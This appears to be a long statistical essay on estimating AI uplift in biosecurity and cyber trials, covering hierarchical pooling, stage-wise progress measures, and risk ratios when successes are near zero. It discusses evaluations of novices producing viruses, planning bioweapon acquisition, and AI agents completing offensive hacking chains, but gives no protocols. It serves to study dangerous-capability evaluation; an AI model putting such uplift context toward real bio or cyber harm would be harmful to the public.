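The AI arm was ahead after two of the three tasks. It fell behind because only four of its 14 virus producers also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of nine in the internet arm. If AI made no difference at this last step, a result at least this bad for the AI arm would occur about one time in five.

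The hierarchical model gives this small comparison much less influence. It estimates AI's effect on cloning from all 153 people, whose success rates were 18% without AI and 16% with it. It then pulls that estimate towards the more favourable results on the other tasks and predicts how often people would complete all three.

Much of the evidence for this shift comes from the easier tasks, because a log odds ratio is most precise when a task has many successes and many failures. In the simplified calculation, the cell culture result is about four times as informative as the count of full completions. Micropipetting, which is not one of the three core tasks, and cell culture together provide 54% of the weight in the average odds ratio of 1.40. Without them, the average falls to 1.23.

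Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* looks at single tasks because their success rates were closer to 50% and differences were easier to detect. It notes that these tasks are less direct proxies for completing the whole sequence.

The raw ratio may have been unlucky, as the model suggests, but the low cloning rate among the AI arm's virus producers could also have another cause. If AI helped less able people through the first two tasks, those people would be more likely to fail at cloning. The person effects partly account for this, because the model predicts lower success on every task for less skilled people. A useful check would be to compare the predicted number of full completions in each arm with the five and four that occurred.

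### A bound for a typical task

Hong and colleagues also used the model to predict how new participants would do on a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, and estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They concluded that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely for a typical task.

That figure applies to single tasks, not the whole workflow, although the raw interval for the core sequence also happens to end at 2.62. Gains on single tasks can compound when a workflow requires all of the tasks. If AI multiplied the success rate on each of three tasks by 1.42, and success on each task was independent of the others, it would multiply the success rate for the whole workflow by 2.9. The gain is smaller when the same skilled people succeed at every task, as they tended to in this trial.

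The model's interval for the trial's core sequence has an upper end of 2.35. This estimate applies to the participants and tasks in the trial, and it is lower than the estimate for a new task, probably because the core sequence includes the disappointing cloning results.

The risk ratio for a "typical" task also depends on how hard that task is, because the model applies the AI effect across tasks as an odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 1.4, a success rate of 78% rises to 83%, a risk ratio of 1.07, while a success rate of 6.6% rises to 9.0%, a risk ratio of 1.36. The estimate of 2.62 is therefore an average over tasks that differ as much as the five in the trial. Someone concerned about one very hard task needs an estimate for tasks of that difficulty.

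### Whether the tasks belong together

Pooling estimates of AI's effect across tasks depends on exchangeability, the assumption that before seeing the results, researchers have no reason to expect AI to help more with one task than another. The tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty, because the model includes a separate effect for each task.

The Active Site team's planning figures imply odds ratios of 4.2 for cloning, 2.4 for virus production and 1.2 for cell culture, so the team did expect AI's effect to differ between tasks. In the trial, the AI arm did worse on cloning and showed its clearest benefit on cell culture. Critics of pooling can point out that the researchers had not considered the tasks interchangeable, but defenders can answer that the researchers' expectations were wrong, so treating the tasks alike would have been more accurate.

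The chat transcripts support the critic on cloning. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the AI models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning. This is a specific reason AI might have helped less with cloning. It emerged only after the trial, but so did the decision to pool. A statistical model could account for it by separating tasks that rely on sequence analysis from those that rely on manual technique, although five tasks are too few to estimate both groups well.

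Pooling also counts some of the cell culture benefit twice, because it makes up part of the apparent benefit in virus production. The AI arm's success rate in virus production was 1.54 times the internet arm's across all participants, but only 1.23 times among those who had already succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that prerequisites, release dates and participants' choice of tasks prevent a clean estimate of AI's effect on any single task. As they describe them, none of the four models explicitly represents the prerequisites.

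The researchers' freedom to choose a model after the trial is a smaller concern, because they chose it by its predictive score, not its risk ratio, and published the results of all four models. The pooled estimates were broadly consistent, while those for individual tasks differed more. But the models could agree and still be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. The risk ratio of 1.32 is a reasonable estimate for planning another trial, but it is weak evidence that AI raised the rate of full completion, since the interval includes a reduction of nearly a third and the analysis was not preregistered.

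### Hierarchical models in other AI evaluations

Testing an AI model repeatedly on many questions produces data with a similar structure. Repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subject area, and subject areas by broader domain. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for such data. The framework fits logistic models of the kind used for the Active Site trial and partially pools the results at each level, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another.

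They argue that "flat" models, which ignore this structure, tend to overestimate effects and produce overconfident conclusions. They recommend hierarchical models especially for tests of AI agents where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluation may have fewer than 20 results.

Two other projects use hierarchical models to avoid treating related results as independent. In *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of an AI tutor, people role-played learners several times with each system, and experts rated each system several times. The researchers used hierarchical regressions so that these repeated measurements would not make their estimates look too certain. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray use a model that groups similar test prompts and accounts for the groups when estimating performance. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, they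 report improvements in mean absolute error of 4% to 73%.

These examples support hierarchical models for repeated and related results, but they do not establish that performance on an easy task predicts performance on a hard one well. Luettgau and colleagues write that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points. Those estimates can still be inaccurate when the only successes come from other tasks.

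The five Active Site tasks differ so much that they provide little information about a sixth. The internet arm's success rates on them ranged from 7% to 78%. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as those rates is Beta(0.45, 0.88), which carries only as much weight as data from 1.3 participants. Suppose 20 novices without AI attempt a sixth laboratory task and all fail. Using this distribution as the prior gives a posterior mean of 2.1% and a 95% upper credible bound of 8.4%. The Jeffreys prior, which uses no task data, gives a bound of 9.0%.

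A researcher could reasonably decide that the sixth task resembles only the three hardest tasks (cloning, virus production and RNA quantification). Their success rates, between 7% and 18%, give a prior with a mean of 12% and a weight of about 30 participants. After the same 20 failures, the posterior mean is 7.3%, more than triple the estimate based on all five tasks, and the bound is about 14%. A full hierarchical model would also allow for the uncertainty in fitting a distribution to three or five tasks, but the researcher would still have to decide which tasks to include.

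## Measuring partial progress instead of final success

Researchers who don't want to use results from other tasks can record how far each person gets on the hard task. Suppose none of 20 people finishes. The exact upper limit on the success rate is 13.9% whether all 20 gave up on the first morning or 15 of them failed only at the last step. A developer would see these as very different results, because a slightly better model might help those 15 people complete the last step. Supporters of progress measures therefore argue that the completion rate is the wrong thing to estimate when hardly anyone finishes.

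### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, drawing on their pilot with ten novices. They want the task in an uplift study to be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance. Few or no controls can finish a resolving task, so a study that follows this advice will usually have almost no successes in the control arm. Segmentation recovers some of the lost information, because participants attempt every part of the task even if they failed the previous one.

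Suppose a task has three stages and 40% of people pass each one. If people have to stop when they fail, about three of 20 reach the last stage. If all three then fail, the exact upper limit on the pass rate for that stage is 63%. In a segmented study, all 20 would attempt the last stage, and if they all failed, the limit would be 13.9%.

The stage-by-stage records from Los Alamos show where people failed. On the first attempt, one person failed on day one, five on day two and none on day three, so most of the difficulty lay in day two's work. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the AI group would still occur in about one study in four.

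The totals after two attempts are less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more control finished on the second attempt, which would make two of five, but they give the total as three of five. Their table of individual results may explain the difference, since it shows that three controls passed all three days but mass spectrometry, the final check for the protein, confirmed it for only two.

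| Result | Internet only | AI plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed on first attempt, protein confirmed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Passed all three days, within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed within two attempts, protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The researchers had defined success as detecting the protein, so the confirmed counts are the better ones to quote. With those counts, the gap on the first attempt is one person instead of two.

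The pilot's designers reject significance tests for uplift studies and want researchers to record the number and type of mistakes in each segment instead. While designing the study, for example, they found that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a pass-or-fail record would have missed. *Press the Red Button, Dave*, a 2026 commentary on the pilot, agrees that uplift is more than a single number and calls for larger laboratory studies that measure more than binary success.

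There is a strong case for detailed records, but it is not a reason to avoid estimating success rates. Because people differ, a study of ten participants is unreliable whether researchers count passes or describe mistakes, and larger randomised groups would make both methods more reliable. The pilot's stage counts are also harder to interpret because some participants received expert help.

### Milestones in the Active Site trial

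The Active Site team preregistered a milestone, an intermediate result, for each task. The table shows how many people reached each milestone and how many completed the task, out of 76 in the internet arm and 77 in the AI arm.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, AI plus internet | Completed, internet only | Completed, AI plus internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 58 | 42 | 53 |
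| Molecular cloning | 18 | 22 | 14 | 12 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| RNA quantification | 7 | 14 | 5 | 8 |

None of the four milestone comparisons is statistically significant. For virus production, more people in the AI arm completed the task than reached its milestone, so at least four of them succeeded without reaching it. This was possible because the milestone was a separate measurement with its own threshold, and a milestone like that cannot serve as a stage on the way to completion.

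Time is another measure of progress. Hong and colleagues calculated the average number of days before success, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole period. For cell culture, the average was 39 days in the internet arm and 33 in the AI arm, a statistically significant difference. For the full core sequence, both averages were about 52 days out of 53, because almost no one finished. Time to completion therefore has the same weakness as the completion rate when successes are rare.

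Most of the milestones also came late in the work, so they could not distinguish people who made a good start from people who never began. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The first step in each task was reporting a start, and later ones included requesting materials, requesting the correct materials and reaching the final result. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI arm for every step except the last step of molecular cloning.

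A result this one-sided would be almost impossible by chance if the 22 comparisons were independent, but they are not. Everyone who reaches a task's fifth step also counts towards the four before it, so a handful of capable people can put one arm ahead at every step. The same people also attempted all four tasks. The pattern is therefore better evidence than any single comparison in the table, but much weaker than 22 independent results would be.

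### One odds ratio for every step

Hong and colleagues analysed the steps with a proportional-odds model, which uses the furthest step each person reached. If *Y* is that step, the model for one task is

log(P(*Y* ≥ *j*)/P(*Y* < *j*)) = *θ*ⱼ + *β* × AI,

where AI is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the internet arm. Each step *j* has its own *θ*ⱼ, which sets how many people reach it without AI. There is only one *β*, so the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of reaching every step by the same amount, *e*^*β*.

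Suppose 80% of people reach an early step without AI, 40% reach a middle step and 5% finish. If the odds ratio is 2 at every step, the model predicts that these rates will rise to 89%, 57% and 9.5% with AI. Most of the evidence for that odds ratio would come from the first two steps, which have many successes and failures to compare. The near-doubling of the completion rate would follow mostly from the assumption that the same odds ratio applies to the last step.

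The model does have an advantage over averaging the number of steps completed. It needs only the order of the steps, so it does not assume that going from step one to step two is as hard as going from step six to step seven.

The team fitted a separate model to each task. The posterior probability that AI increased the odds of getting further ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%. These probabilities are about progress in general, but a reader could easily mistake them for probabilities that AI raised the completion rate. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a 2026 commentary, makes the opposite mistake. It describes the trial's 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but that figure is the pooled model's risk ratio for succeeding at a typical task.

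The counts allow a rough check of the equal-effect assumption. In cell culture, the odds ratio is 1.68 for the milestone and 1.79 for completion, which fits the assumption well. In molecular cloning, it is 1.29 for the milestone and 0.82 for completion, so a single odds ratio averages a benefit at one step with a disadvantage at another.

Researchers could estimate a separate odds ratio for the last step, but they would learn little from it. The 95% interval for completing cloning runs from about 0.35 to 1.9, so the data at that step are consistent with both a large disadvantage and a near-doubling of the odds. The proportional-odds model gives a more precise estimate only because it also uses data from the earlier steps.

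### Why stage rates cannot simply be multiplied

Stage results also tempt people to estimate a rare outcome by multiplying the rates for its parts. Because virus production required success at cell culture, completing Active Site's core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If those two successes were independent, the rates would be

AI plus internet: 15.6% × 18.2% = 2.8%

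internet only: 18.4% × 11.8% = 2.2%.

The observed success rates were 5.2% in the AI arm and 6.6% in the internet arm. Multiplication gives an estimate of about half the observed rate for the AI arm and about a third for the internet arm, which puts the AI arm ahead when it was slightly behind.

The product is too low because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the other. In the internet arm, 5 of the 9 people who produced virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with 9 of the 67 who did not produce virus. In the AI arm, the figures were 4 of 14 and 8 of 63.

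A simple example shows how far shared skill can distort the product. Suppose one person in five passes each of three stages 60% of the time, and everyone else passes each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 20% at every stage, and multiplying gives 0.8%. The true completion rate is

0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 4.4%,

more than five times as high. An error in this direction is dangerous in a safety study, because it makes a skilled minority disappear from the estimate.

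The error can also go the other way. If people have limited time, working on one task leaves less time for another, so success at one may make success at the other less likely. Without knowing who succeeded at both, a researcher can say only that the combined rate is no higher than the lower of the two individual rates. In the AI arm, that would have allowed a combined rate anywhere from 0% to 15.6%.

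If different people attempt different segments of a study, the data can't show how many people would succeed at more than one. If the same people attempt every segment, researchers can count this directly, but they still haven't tested whether one person's output is good enough to use in the next stage. The Active Site trial was partly segmented, since participants received the DNA for virus production instead of making it themselves. Hong and colleagues list this as a limitation, because nobody carried out the work from end to end.

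### Cyber trials

Computer attacks can be divided into stages, and Meta used these to measure participants' progress in an early uplift study of its Llama 3 model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports the results for 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and Llama 3. The researchers recorded which of four stages each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges on a machine, and how long each stage took.

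According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), neither experts nor novices completed significantly more phases with the model. This result is hard to interpret because everyone worked without Llama 3 first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second hour, and the two challenges may have differed in difficulty. Of the 85 people scheduled to take part, 23 did not complete both hours.

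The UK AI Security Institute later commissioned a larger, randomised trial from RAND, a research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. Half had access to AI models. Nearly everyone failed to finish the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with a technical background. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

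AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Better skills could help someone later in the attack, while extra motivation would mostly increase the number of people who try.

They also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this was not statistically significant either. That comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helps weaker people finish, the AI arm's finishers include some who would have failed without it, so the two groups of finishers differ in ability.

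Organisers can avoid a success rate of zero by offering many challenges and counting the participants who solve at least one. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. About 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. Teams chose their own category, so part of the difference may come from which teams chose to use AI.

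In tests of AI agents working alone, the ranking of models can depend on how partial progress is scored. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four models on ten simulated machines from a hacking practice site. None fully compromised a machine, but they completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average, taking the best of ten runs on each machine. Llama 4 Maverick had a slightly higher average than Qwen3-Coder (54.2% against 53.7%), but Qwen3-Coder got further on its best machine (83% of the steps against 67%). The result on the best machine may be the better guide to the risk of a complete break-in. The agents were given a list of the steps, which a real attacker would have to work out.

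### Counting errors in plans

Some trials ask participants to plan laboratory work rather than carry it out. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Anthropic ran extended trials of this kind with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, testing whether novices could plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The models gave notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

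An expert can judge whether a plan would work as a whole, but a single critical error is enough to make a plan fail, so long plans by novices may all fail. Counting the critical errors in each plan can reveal an improvement even if every plan has at least one.

Turning that score back into a success rate is much harder. If errors occur independently and at the same average rate for everyone, the number of errors per plan follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of an error-free plan is *e*^(−*λ*), where *λ* is the mean number of errors. But some people make far fewer errors than average. If people's error rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 2 and the same mean, the chance of an error-free plan is (1 + *λ*/2)^(−2).

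| Mean critical errors per plan | Error-free plans, everyone alike | Error-free plans, people differ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.1% |

In both columns, AI access that lowered the mean from six errors to four would remove a third of the errors. The share of error-free plans would rise more than sevenfold if everyone were alike, but would less than double if people differed in this way. With ten people per arm, researchers could estimate the mean reasonably well and still not know which column to use.

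A detailed plan also has more places for a mistake than a vague one, so graders who count errors need to count missing steps as errors too. Errors differ in how easy they are to find and fix after a failed attempt, so a planner with one error that nobody could diagnose may be further from success than a planner with three obvious ones.

### Whether progress predicts completion

Critics of progress measures can accept that AI helps people get further in a task but doubt that it helps them finish. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are intermediate results measured in place of the outcome patients care about. A treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome.

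Molecular cloning is the clearest example in the Active Site trial. More people reached the milestone with AI than without it (22 versus 18), but only 12 of the 22 completed the task, compared with 14 of the 18 in the internet arm. If AI made no difference after the milestone, a gap at least this unfavourable to the AI arm would occur about one time in nine. People in the AI arm also requested their first cloning materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else. Some of their early progress may therefore reflect confidence, since participants got credit in the step count for starting a task and for requesting the wrong materials.

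Results on written tasks are an even less reliable guide to laboratory success. In the *In Silico* study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They used several of the same models as the Active Site participants. The comparison is loose because the tasks and people were different, but anyone who had treated written answers as progress towards laboratory success would have expected a much larger effect than Active Site found.

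Hong and colleagues reply that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, even if they didn't finish within eight weeks. This is reasonable when the obstacle is time, as it may have been for people who were slow to learn cell culture. It is less convincing when the obstacle is bad advice, because more weeks with models that gave wrong DNA sequences might not have helped anyone finish cloning.

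A stronger reply is that progress data are most useful for predicting what a better model would do. Suppose again that none of 20 people finishes, and a researcher puts a uniform prior on the chance of reaching the last step and another on the chance of passing it once there. The researcher can then update the two chances separately and multiply them to estimate the chance of finishing, because the second applies only to people who reached the last step.

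| People who reached the last step | Estimated chance of reaching it | Estimated chance of passing it | Estimated completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 of 20 | 13.6% | 25% | 3.4% |
| 8 of 20 | 40.9% | 10% | 4.1% |
| 16 of 20 | 77.3% | 5.6% | 4.3% |

The estimated completion rate is nearly the same whether two people or 16 reach the last step, because 16 failures there are also strong evidence that the step is hard. But the rows lead to very different forecasts. If a new model gave everyone who reached the last step a 50% chance of passing it, the completion rate would be about 39% in the bottom row but still only 2% in the top row.

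This has already happened with the RAND challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a retest using Claude Code, a tool that lets an AI model run commands itself. With simple prompts and minimal human oversight, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People using 2025 chatbots had eight hours and almost never finished the harder challenges. Claude Code took over most of the steps that people had been failing, so the retest does not show that their earlier progress would have led to success. It does show that a barrier at the last step can disappear quickly when people no longer have to do the work themselves.

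*From Protocol to Pipette* raises a similar possibility for biology, in which a novice uses AI to plan an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. Success would then depend much more on the quality of the plan and much less on the novice's skill at the bench. A study could not estimate the success rate for that arrangement from completed laboratory work alone, but scoring the plans as well would measure at least part of what determines it.

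## Comparing two arms when both success rates are near zero

To measure uplift, researchers compare the results of participants who have AI with those of participants who don't. When both arms have almost no successes, the estimate can depend heavily on whether researchers report a difference or a ratio, and on which prior they use.

### A difference of −1.4 points or a ratio of 0.79

In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues report a risk difference (the AI arm's rate minus the internet arm's) of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Their risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

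They calculated the interval for the difference with Newcombe's method, which combines the two arms' Wilson intervals. The difference would be lowest if the AI arm's true rate were near the bottom of its interval (2.0%, or 3.2 points below the observed rate) and the internet arm's were near the top (14.5%, or 7.9 points above). Both are unlikely to happen at once, so the method combines the distances like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

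√(3.2² + 7.9²) = 8.5.

Subtracting 8.5 from −1.4 gives −9.9. The upper end comes from the opposite distances.

A ratio depends on the data in another way. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, give the standard formula for its precision. If *s* and *n* are the successes and participants in each arm, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is

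√(1/*s*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*s*₂ − 1/*n*₂).

With four and five successes, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.65, and almost all of it comes from the 1/4 and 1/5 terms. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.22 to 2.8, close to the one from the Koopman method that Hong and colleagues used. If the trial had enrolled ten times as many people and still had only nine successes, the ratio would have been just as uncertain, but the interval for the difference would have shrunk to about one percentage point either side of zero. If the trial had produced the planned 14 and 31 successes, the upper end of the ratio's interval would have been about three times the lower end, compared with 11 times in the actual trial.

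Independent beta priors, updated separately with each arm's results, give similar answers.

| Method | Risk difference, points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Probability that the AI rate is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | not applicable |
| Uniform priors, posterior median | −1.3 (−9.5 to 6.6) | 0.81 (0.24 to 2.66) | 36.5% |
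| Jeffreys priors, posterior median | −1.3 (−9.3 to 6.3) | 0.80 (0.21 to 2.79) | 35.9% |

The last column uses an exact formula from *The 2 × 2 Table* (Howard, 1998). The choice between the two priors hardly matters here. The Jeffreys priors give a narrower interval for the difference but a wider one for the ratio, because they put more probability on very low rates, where a tiny absolute change is a large proportional change.

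The upper limit of 2.62 in the first row matches the hierarchical model's limit for a typical new task only by coincidence.

### How few successes decide significance

Fisher's exact test would have given a one-sided P-value below 0.05 only if at least eight of the Active Site trial's nine successes had been in the AI arm. A seven-to-two split, which most readers would consider a clear advantage, gives 0.086.

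The table shows how many successes the AI arm would have needed for significance, given the number in the internet arm.

| Successes among 76 without AI | Fewest successes among 77 with AI for P below 0.05 | One-sided P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.041 |

If nobody had succeeded without AI, four successes with AI would have given a P-value of 0.062, and five would have given 0.030. One participant's outcome would have determined whether the trial reported a significant effect, so a decision should not depend on whether such a result falls just above or below 0.05.

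Statisticians have long argued over whether Fisher's test is too cautious. Suppose a study has 20 people per arm and the true success rate is 5% in both. The test needs a split of at least five successes to none, or six to one, to reach significance, so it gives a false positive in only about one study in a thousand, far below its nominal rate of 5%. Howard nevertheless recommends it to researchers who don't want to use priors. He thinks the main alternative, the uncorrected chi-square test, is not cautious enough, because its one-sided P-value is close to the posterior probability from independent Jeffreys priors. Independent priors treat what is known about one arm as unrelated to the other, and he thinks researchers rarely have good reason to do that.

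### When nobody succeeds without AI

Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed with AI and none of 20 without it. The risk difference is 10 percentage points, and Newcombe's method gives an interval from −7.7 to 30.1. The risk ratio is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

Fisher's one-sided P-value is the chance that both successes fall in the AI arm if AI makes no difference:

(20/40) × (19/39) = 0.24.

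With uniform priors, the posterior is Beta(3, 19) for the AI arm and Beta(1, 21) for the control arm. The probability that the control rate is higher is

(19 × 20 × 21)/(40 × 41 × 42) = 0.116,

so the probability that the AI rate is higher is 88%. Jeffreys priors raise it to 93%.

The P-value of 24% is the probability of a split at least this extreme if AI has no effect. Subtracting it from 100% does not give the probability that AI helps. The posterior probability of 88% is the probability that the success rate is higher with AI, but it depends on the priors and was already 50% before anyone attempted the task. It also includes any advantage, however small. Under the same uniform priors, the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is 71%.

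The two calculations agree under a particular prior. Howard recounts a 1969 result that Fisher's P-value equals the posterior probability that the control rate is higher, if the analyst first adds one imaginary success to the control arm and one imaginary failure to the AI arm. In this example, both are exactly 24%. Hardly anyone would choose a prior that favors the control arm this way, but the result helps explain why Fisher's test seems cautious to people who prefer uniform priors.

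### Why the average ratio is infinite

A researcher can still calculate a posterior distribution for the ratio, because the control rate is uncertain rather than known to be zero. With independent priors, the posterior mean of the ratio is the mean AI rate multiplied by the mean of one divided by the control rate. If the control arm's posterior is Beta(*a*, *b*), that second mean is

(*a* + *b* − 1)/(*a* − 1)

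when *a* is above 1, and infinite when *a* is 1 or less. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, *a* is 1 under the uniform prior and 1/2 under the Jeffreys prior, so the mean ratio is infinite under both. The posterior leaves too much probability on control rates so close to zero that dividing by them gives enormous values. A computer that simulates the posterior will still print a finite average, but the number can change wildly from one run to the next.

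The median and the interval remain finite, so researchers should report those.

| Priors, 2 of 20 against none of 20 | Median risk ratio | 95% credible interval | Difference between posterior means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.8 | 0.45 to 113 | 9.1 points |
| Jeffreys | 9.4 | 0.54 to 4,500 | 9.5 points |

Switching priors more than doubles the median ratio of the two success rates and multiplies the upper end of its interval by 40, but it changes the difference between the rates by less than half a percentage point. Any finite upper end for the ratio comes from the prior, because 20 failures in the control arm are compatible with a control success rate of one in a million.

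Möller and Ahrenfeldt analysed the same counts with the arm that had no successes in the numerator, which avoids dividing by zero. When inverted, their interval from uniform priors runs from 0.41 to 139. It differs slightly from the one in the table, probably because they estimated it by simulation, which is imprecise in the far tails. They also calculated five intervals for the odds ratio without a prior. All five started at zero, so they have no upper limit when inverted.

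They argue that researchers should always report an interval in this situation instead of concluding that the study is uninformative. This is good advice because the lower end of the interval is informative. Here it is about one half, so the study doesn't rule out that AI makes no difference or even lowers the success rate somewhat. If 10 of 100 people had succeeded with AI and none of 100 without it, their interval, once inverted, would have started at about 2.5.

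### Adding half a success to each cell

The usual way to avoid dividing by zero is a continuity correction, which adds a small number, usually 0.5, to the successes and failures in both arms. If 2 of 20 participants succeed in one arm and none of 20 succeed in the other, the corrected rates are 2.5/21 and 0.5/21, and the risk ratio is 5.

These corrected rates equal the posterior means under Jeffreys priors, so the correction acts as a prior, although researchers who use it seldom describe it as one. Adding a different number is equivalent to choosing a different prior.

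| Added to each cell | Equivalent prior | Risk ratio, 2 of 20 against none of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | 3 |
| 0.5 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 5 |
| 0.05 | Beta(0.05, 0.05) | 41 |

The last row uses a rule that adds one divided by the size of the opposite arm. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* describes this rule as preferable to adding 0.5, especially when the arms differ in size. For example, if none of 20 people succeed with AI and none of 40 succeed without it, adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.95 solely because the arms are unequal, while the other rule gives exactly 1. But that rule gives a ratio of 41 when two people succeed with AI and none without it, so it is a poor choice for estimating the size of an effect in a single study.

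The choice can also change a conclusion. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* reports that a statistically significant effect in a set of trials of the blood thinner heparin disappeared when the researchers added trials with no events in either arm and used the rule based on the opposite arm's size.

Möller and Ahrenfeldt object that adding 1 to each cell turns 40 participants into 44, which makes the interval too narrow. They also see no clear probabilistic meaning in adding half a person to a cell. The Jeffreys prior provides one, but their first objection still holds, because an analyst who puts the corrected counts into a standard formula treats imaginary results as data. Using the prior explicitly in a Bayesian analysis avoids this and shows readers what the researcher assumed.

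*Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis*, a paper on two skin drugs, objects to the correction for a different reason. With one event against none, the corrected ratio is 3.0 instead of infinity, which the paper calls an artificial reduction. But infinity was never a believable estimate, so the lower figure is no reason to avoid the correction. The paper also warns that corrected ratios become unstable when event rates are below 5%, though the number of events matters more than the rate. In the Active Site trial, the rates were only slightly above 5%, but adding 0.5 to each cell changes the ratio only from 0.79 to 0.81 because both arms had several successes.

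### Absolute and relative uplift

A ratio can mislead even when researchers know it precisely. AI that raises a success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies it by five, as does AI that raises it from 10% to 50%. But among 1,000 people who attempt the task, the first increase adds four successes and the second adds 400. Someone estimating how many more people could cause harm needs the difference between the two rates and the number of people likely to try.

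An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% is also much harder to detect than one from 10% to 50%. For a 90% chance of a significant result, a study would need roughly 3,000 people per arm to detect the first, but only about 20 per arm to detect the second. An uplift study of ordinary size therefore cannot rule out a fivefold increase from a very low rate, and any report that it found no uplift should include this limitation.

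According to *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, current recommendations for studies with no events in the control group include reporting only the absolute difference. That is reasonable for the study's own participants, but the difference may not carry over to other people. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10% in a trial, but the people of concern have only a 0.5% success rate without it. Their rate with AI would be 5.5% if it adds the same five percentage points, but 1% if it doubles their rate as it did in the trial. A trial with a handful of successes cannot determine which prediction is better. Researchers can report the difference, the ratio and the raw counts for both arms so that readers can make either calculation.

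### Priors that link the two arms

Independent priors treat the arms as unrelated, even if both arms get the same prior. Suppose a researcher learns that novices without AI succeed 2% of the time. Under an independent uniform prior, the AI arm's expected rate is still 50%, and the probability that AI helps is 98%. Almost nobody believes this before a study. The two arms contain the same kind of people doing the same task, so a low rate in one is a reason to expect a low rate in the other.

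Howard links the arms through their log odds. Given the control arm's log odds, his prior for the AI arm's log odds is

log odds(AI) ~ Normal(log odds(control), *σ*²).

A small *σ* means the researcher expects the two rates to be close. Howard suggests *σ* = 1 as a standard choice. If the control rate is 2%, this prior gives a 95% probability that the AI rate is between 0.3% and 13%.

When 2 of 20 people succeed with AI and none of 20 succeed without it, this prior gives an 80% probability that the success rate is higher with AI, compared with 88% under uniform priors and 93% under Jeffreys priors. For the Active Site trial, it gives a probability of about 38%, close to the results under the other two priors.

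In one of Howard's examples, 2 of 172 people succeeded in one group and 9 of 171 in the other, rates as low as those in many uplift studies. The probability that the first group has the higher true rate is 1.3% under Jeffreys priors and 1.7% under uniform priors. Under the linked prior, it is 2.9% if *σ* is 1, but 8.5% if *σ* is 1/2. The strength of the link therefore matters much more than the choice between the usual default priors.

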